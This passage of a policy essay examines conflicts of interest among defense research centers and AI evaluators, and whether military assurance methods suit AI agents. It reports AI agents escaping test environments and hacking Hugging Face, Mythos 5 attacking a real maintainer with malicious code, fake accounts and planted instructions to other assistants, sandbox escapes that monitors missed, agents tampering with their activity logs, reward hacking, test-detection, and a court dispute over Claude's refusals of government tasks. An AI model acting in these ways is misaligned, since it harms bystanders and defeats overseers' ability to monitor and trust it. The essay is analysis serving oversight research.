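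An agency that pressures a center to withhold bad findings, even occasionally, can rely less on the center's favorable reports. Suppose one government test in five has a serious flaw, and a center finds 80 percent of the flaws and never raises a false alarm. If the center reports every flaw it finds, a test that gets a clean report has about a 5 percent chance of being flawed. If it withholds half of the flaws it finds, the chance rises to about 13 percent.

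### Laboratories that want to use AI

The weapons laboratories have another conflict of interest, because they want to use the models they help assess. In January 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to run its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for researchers at all three laboratories. Later that year, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, by Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos (2025), called for closer partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies. It said the government could hardly use the most powerful models for important defense needs, and blamed a shortage of computing equipment and slow purchasing rules.

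If Los Alamos came to depend on a model for its research, reporting a serious flaw could deprive its own scientists of a tool and annoy the supplier. The lab's testers might also grow used to the model's faults.

Testers who are also users have some advantage because they find weaknesses that a short test would miss, and wanting to use AI does not make them complacent about it. Generous and colleagues warn that an AI system outside human control could become a new kind of threat, call the safeguards on current models "notoriously brittle," and want the laboratories to investigate AI threats on a large scale. These warnings are part of their argument for moving faster. A laboratory that shares both their alarm and their wish to move faster could be frank about what a model might do in an enemy's hands and still be too lenient in judging whether its own staff should rely on it.

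### Growing missions and renewal without competition

A sponsor can in theory replace a center that does poor work, but GAO found that sponsors' renewal reviews, though extensive, did not include formal surveys of who else could do the job. The centers' missions were also so broad that almost any task could fit them. Lincoln Laboratory's was to conduct research and development "pertinent to national defense." When the department told sponsors to identify work that did not need a center, they identified about $43 million worth, or 4 percent of planned funding. Convenience also seems to have mattered. In an inspector general's survey of 229 projects, about 30 percent of the officials who requested the work said that ease and speed had influenced their choice of a center.

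England's task force went further. It judged the centers' work to be of high quality but thought that companies could do much of it, possibly better. It wanted the department to limit each center to research that nobody else could do, open the rest to competition, and close any center that became too small as a result. Senior officials who used the centers objected so strongly that the board's chairman attached the department's response to the report.

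The centers' defenders have a reasonable case. The centers accept limits on their other work, have no shareholders, keep experts together for decades, and have a reputation for objectivity to protect. GAO itself acknowledged in 1988 that open competition would fundamentally change the relationship that makes the centers useful.

A center without shareholders can still have financial motives. Auditors who reviewed how MITRE spent its fees in fiscal year 1993 judged only 11 percent of the spending ordinary and necessary for running its center. The rest included lavish entertainment and personal expenses for company officers. Mistakes put a center's reputation at risk only if other people find out about them, which may never happen when the work is secret.

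A center that has to bid for its contract every few years has a reason to please its sponsor. Assured renewal makes it easier for a center to report findings the sponsor dislikes, but it also protects a center whose work has become mediocre. Competition would therefore make more sense for routine testing, where a buyer can compare results, than for a judgment the buyer may not want to hear.

### Assessors who depend on developers or donors

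A developer's own safety staff can see training data, internal messages and unreleased models that outsiders rarely see, but they depend on the developer for their jobs. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

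The dispute involved METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

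The public accounts do not settle who was right. A company has legitimate secrets, and an employee could mishandle them while raising a valid concern. But OpenAI decided which communications broke its rules, and its explanation was so brief that remaining staff could not easily tell what they were still allowed to say. The three researchers feared that the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

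METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August, so the public did learn bad news from an outside evaluator. METR has relied mainly on donations, so it doesn't need developers as customers, but it still needs their permission to see most of what it evaluates. A company that dislikes one report can decline to invite it back. Donors can also influence an evaluator. If they fund it because they think AI is dangerous, it may find it awkward to report that an AI system lacks an ability they fear.

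The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an organization to accredit evaluators and provide funding. The paper objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because American and British government institutes also test models. But a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator has the same kind of influence that worried Congress about STL.

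### When each kind of assessor can deliver bad news

A sponsored center is in a good position to report that a company's product does not work, because the agency buying the product usually wants to know. The center needs more protection to report that the agency's own test does not work. The agency should commit the money, staff time and access before the study begins, so that it cannot withdraw them when the results look bad. The center should also have the right to send its full report to cleared readers outside the department, such as a congressional committee or GAO, and the agency should have to respond to the report in writing.

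Sponsors have accepted unusual terms before. When the University of Rochester agreed to run the Center for Naval Analyses in 1967, it demanded that 23 percent of the budget go to research the center chose for itself. The contract also provided for wider distribution of the center's studies.

Another remedy is to choose a different sponsor. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recommends a new FFRDC under the Commerce Department. Congress's ban on new Defense Department centers would not prevent this. Engineers there could criticize an NSA test without criticizing their own department. But the laboratory would also help promote exports, so its engineers might hesitate to report a flaw in an American model that Commerce wanted to help sell abroad.

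Testers at a weapons laboratory can report that a model is unfit for the laboratory's own use if they have separate funding and do not answer to the managers who want the model. Sandia's nuclear weapon assessors have similar independence.

A developer's employees need written rules, agreed in advance, about what they may tell an outside evaluator. They also need someone other than their employer to decide whether they have broken those rules. The evaluator needs access that the developer cannot cut off after a critical report. If the evaluator depends on donations, it should also have several donors with different views and commit, before it knows its results, to publishing them.

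## Whether defense assurance carries over to AI safety research

AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, including harm that nobody ordered. The argument that methods from missiles, warheads and rockets will serve this purpose has five premises:

1. Engineers can list a system's hazards before anyone uses it.
2. The system they test is the one people will use.
3. Its safeguards fail independently.
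4. Its behavior under test shows how it will behave in use.
5. A responsible official can accept the risk that remains.

If all five hold for an AI system, the old methods should provide about as much assurance for it as they do for a missile. The five did not hold perfectly for missiles either, so how well the methods carry over depends on how much worse the five fit AI. That depends on whether the system is a narrow classifier, such as the network that sorts satellite pictures, or a general model or agent.

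### Listing the hazards

The picture sorter can only send a picture to an analyst or file it, so engineers can quickly list its two possible errors. Listing the causes, such as snow or camouflage, takes longer, but a cause they overlook still leads to one of those errors.

An agent with internet access can do most of what a person can do at a keyboard. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes how the model attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions.

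Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given it internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. UK AISI also reports that in another test, which a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing system.

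A defense engineer could fairly reply that anyone could have listed the general hazard, an agent acting on computers outside the test, without foreseeing the fake accounts. Cutting off the internet largely removes that hazard. Sandia's engineers reasoned similarly when they stopped trying to predict every crash and concentrated on keeping stray energy away from a bomb's detonators. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring.

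But a system is easier to isolate in a test than in use. The Defense Department's planned Agent Network has to search live intelligence and operational systems to be useful, so engineers cannot isolate it from everything it might damage.

### Testing the system that people will use

An agency can install exactly the image classifier it tested, with the same network, though the images it receives may change. A general model's behavior also depends on its instructions, its tools and the software around it, so a model with the same weights can behave differently in a test and in service.

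OpenAI has measured this difference. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, had its successor write the next reply, and counted how often the successor misbehaved. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking," a way of gaming the reward a model receives in training. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. A service that sends ten million replies a day would have 3,520 cases a day at that rate, instead of the predicted 170.

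Most of that error came from differences between the test environment and the live one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error for any type of misbehavior would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Rates of misbehavior also often varied more while a model was in service than they changed when a new model replaced it. OpenAI had updated the models' instructions while they were in service, which may explain part of the variation.

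UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are emerging during development, so some now arise before there is a finished version to test. Unlike a half-built missile, which cannot launch, a half-trained model may already be able to run code.

### Safeguards that share a weakness

The agency could back up its picture sorter with radar. Clouds can hide a launcher from a camera but not from radar, so the two would fail for largely different reasons. An enemy who knew about both systems might still find a way to fool them.

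Developers typically protect against a misbehaving agent by having a second AI model read its actions and written reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). However, bad reasoning can mislead both models. Mythos 5 often concluded, on poor grounds, that the maintainer it was attacking was not a real person. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues identified favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

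They add that in a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions. This is a common-cause failure, since the same bad argument overcomes the agent's restraint and misleads the monitor.

Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one task in 100, and the monitor misses 5 percent of the attempts. Undetected harm then occurs in one task in 2,000. But if the agent writes a plausible excuse for half of its attempts, and the monitor accepts 80 percent of those excuses, the rate rises to about one task in 235.

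A monitor that checks only the agent's actions would ignore the excuses, but it has its own limits. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the UK institute's December report, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In one experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it went ahead, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

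Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64 percent of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. It was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take the student about six minutes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI acknowledging "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning.

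The UK institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that requires long reasoning or is hard to hide. But engineers would need strong evidence that two AI safeguards fail for different reasons before multiplying their failure rates, as Sandia did for its strong links. It is better to pair an AI monitor with a simple network rule that blocks certain connections than with a second AI monitor, because arguments can't change what the rule blocks.

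### Behavior under test and in use

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three conditions for inferring real-world safety from a test. The test must include enough trials to detect a difference that matters, its inputs must represent those in use, and a good result must reflect actual safety instead of a learned ability to pass. The picture sorter does not detect when it is being tested, so engineers can meet these conditions by running enough tests on new, representative pictures.

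General models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that suspects a test may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, says safety benchmarks make a "silent assumption" that test behavior is a reliable guide to real behavior.

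The effect of suspecting a test varies. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, including some that involved controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test, compared with 39 percent of its other episodes. But the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a test and that the "correct" response might be to refuse an order to pour a liquid, but it poured the liquid anyway.

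Even if suspecting a test only occasionally changes a model's behavior, it can badly distort an estimate of how often the model misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 20 percent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, the testers will measure a rate of about 1.8 percent. If it suspects a test in only 10 percent of real tasks, the real rate will be about 18 percent. Running more tests would only measure the 1.8 percent more precisely.

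Asking the model what it would do is an unreliable alternative. Järviniemi and colleagues reran the Mythos 5 incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With more evidence, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed its task with all 16, it attacked every time. With an added section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked in conditions where they said an attack would cause harm, though the size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question.

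OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations is a partial remedy, because models were much less suspicious of it than of ordinary tests. When a type of misbehavior became noticeably more or less common, the method correctly predicted the direction 84 percent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, its estimates were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The method also needs records of real use. The first military agent of its kind would have none, and the records of similar systems might be classified.

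### Accepting risk on behalf of other people

An official deciding whether to accept the picture sorter's remaining risk can look at its tested miss rate and a description of the pictures that rate applies to. The official can also formally accept a general agent's remaining risk, but often without a trustworthy failure rate on which to base the decision.

The official may also be accepting a risk to people who have no say. Under MIL-STD-882E, a system's future users have a say over serious and high risks, but bystanders do not. Civilian safety standards, by contrast, tie tolerable risk to the current values of society, at least in principle. Braun and colleagues note that the people a defense system endangers may not be the ones making decisions about it.

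Defense work exposed people to risks without their consent before AI did. Nobody asked the people of Goldsboro whether they would accept hydrogen bombs overhead. But a bomber endangers people near its route, while a connected AI agent can affect strangers anywhere, as the software maintainer's case shows.

### What "safe" means in a military standard

Even if all five premises held, the methods would only provide assurance against what the military counts as a safety risk. Braun and colleagues divide the harm associated with a defense system into three categories, shown here for a missile battery that protects a city:

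| Harm | Example | How the military treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended harm from the system | Debris from an interception falls on a house | As a safety risk to reduce |
| Intended harm from the system | The missile destroys an attacking aircraft | As a matter for commanders and the laws of war |
| Harm from an outside threat | An attacking aircraft gets through and bombs a power station | As a risk to weigh when deciding whether to deploy the system |

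They defend leaving intended harm out of safety engineering because a weapon that engineers had to make harmless would have no purpose. This is sensible for a missile battery, but it also means that a weapon that works as ordered counts as safe, whatever the order. If an official tells an AI agent to compile files on peaceful protesters and it does so accurately, the safety engineers have no accident to investigate. Courts, Congress or the agent's operators would have to object, and they can object only if they know about the order.

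### A model that succeeds and misleads

An agent that plans military supply flights could complete 1,000 missions with every delivery on time and nobody hurt, and still mislead its evaluators. It could give false reasons for its choices and hide its ability to turn off its own activity log.

The agent's record is excellent by the standards of reliability and mission assurance. Whether it meets the safety standard is less clear. Engineers could list the deception as a hazard because it might someday cause an accident, but they would have no good way to estimate how likely that is. A thousand successes would normally support a failure rate below about 0.3 percent. That estimate assumes that future missions will be like past ones. The evaluators have lost assurance, even though there has been no accident, because they can no longer rely on what the agent has shown them to judge whether its behavior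 will stay the same.

Defense organizations would class a person who acted like this as an insider threat. An officer who lied to investigators would probably lose their clearance, even with a perfect record. The military could therefore treat the agent as a security problem even if the military's safety standard did not classify it as one. But security investigators usually look for motives such as money, resentment or loyalty to another country, which would do little to explain the agent's behavior.

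The example is partly real. 凤凰网科技 reports that, according to OpenAI, its agents tried to tamper with their own activity records and weaken monitoring of its internal work. Their reasoning stayed visible in these cases, and the outside evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully falsified it.

### What a defense sponsor pays to learn

The best-known AI work by defense research centers fits the military idea of safety. MITRE's attack catalog, RAND's security levels and the weapons laboratories' chatbot tests mostly concern misuse and cyberattacks, and MITRE's assurance process focuses largely on reliability. This work is useful, and much of it protects the public as well as the armed forces.

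A defense sponsor has less reason to pay for research on harm to people outside its missions, on which lawful uses of AI should be off limits, or on whether models pursue aims of their own. The program manager for the agent that plans supply flights, for example, would have no reason to commission a study of these questions. However, public examples cannot show how sponsors divide their money, and classified programs may cover some of these topics. Staff at Los Alamos have publicly warned about AI systems outside human control.

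The UK institute's work is evidence that a government security organization can study such questions. It examined why Mythos 5 ignored the limits of its task, published the results and shared its records with METR. But the institute is part of the British government's science department, so it does not work for the people who want to use the model in the military.

In June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum urging national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directs agencies to guard leading models and data centers against foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). These priorities favor research on preventing theft and deploying systems. Laboratories may still study other risks, but those with deadlines are likely to postpone open-ended questions.

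That month, the Defense Department's review of its research organizations found hiring problems, which make postponement more likely. Classified projects also require clearances. New employees may have to wait for one, and most foreign researchers cannot get one, which excludes many AI specialists.

### Why commanders may want control

Defense users may well demand controllable systems without outside pressure. An agent that gives false reports could lead a commander to attack the wrong place, and one that pursues its own aims could disobey an order. An enemy could exploit either fault. Armed forces also have more experience than most customers in supervising dangerous equipment, and they know that an accident can kill their own people.

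The history of nuclear weapons supports only part of this case. The government paid for coded locks and safety switches, but the Army objected to a safety sensor that might reduce reliability, and the Air Force bypassed the B61-5 bomb's strong link. Commanders are therefore likely to support controls that prevent failed missions, and less likely to support controls that delay or complicate missions.

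Defense organizations also want control for themselves. A perfectly controllable agent would follow a commander's bad orders as readily as good ones, so whether anyone else should be able to build limits into it remains an open question.

### The dispute over limits on Claude

Anthropic and the Defense Department fought over that question in 2026. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require that AI contracts allow "any lawful use," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk," and three days later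 the department ordered it removed from defense systems within 180 days.

The department used a 2018 law about information technology that could endanger national security. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use, among other things. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

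On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation already under way. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

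The department holds that it cannot depend on a product that may refuse a lawful task. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court's majority took seriously the department's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. There is also a democratic argument for this position, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier's executives.

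Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. CCIA, a technology trade association, also objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

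A refusal that is a reliability failure for a commander can also protect a person under surveillance. The department's argument is strongest when the refusal is unexpected, because a unit cannot easily switch models in the middle of an operation. It is weaker when both sides know the limit in advance, because the department can plan to use something else. The disagreement over the overseas operation suggests that a written limit does not always provide that warning.

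The court decided only that the department could exclude a supplier, not whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance by AI would be safe or wise. Under "any lawful use," that judgment is left to Congress and the courts, which may not learn about a classified use until long after it begins.

The ruling gives AI companies a financial reason to avoid built-in limits on military use. Engineers at a center sponsored by the Defense Department would have to ask the department to fund research on limits it has already refused to accept from a supplier. They might more easily get funding for research on making a model's refusals predictable. Commanders could then find out before an operation which tasks a model will decline, and companies could write limits that leave less room for dispute.
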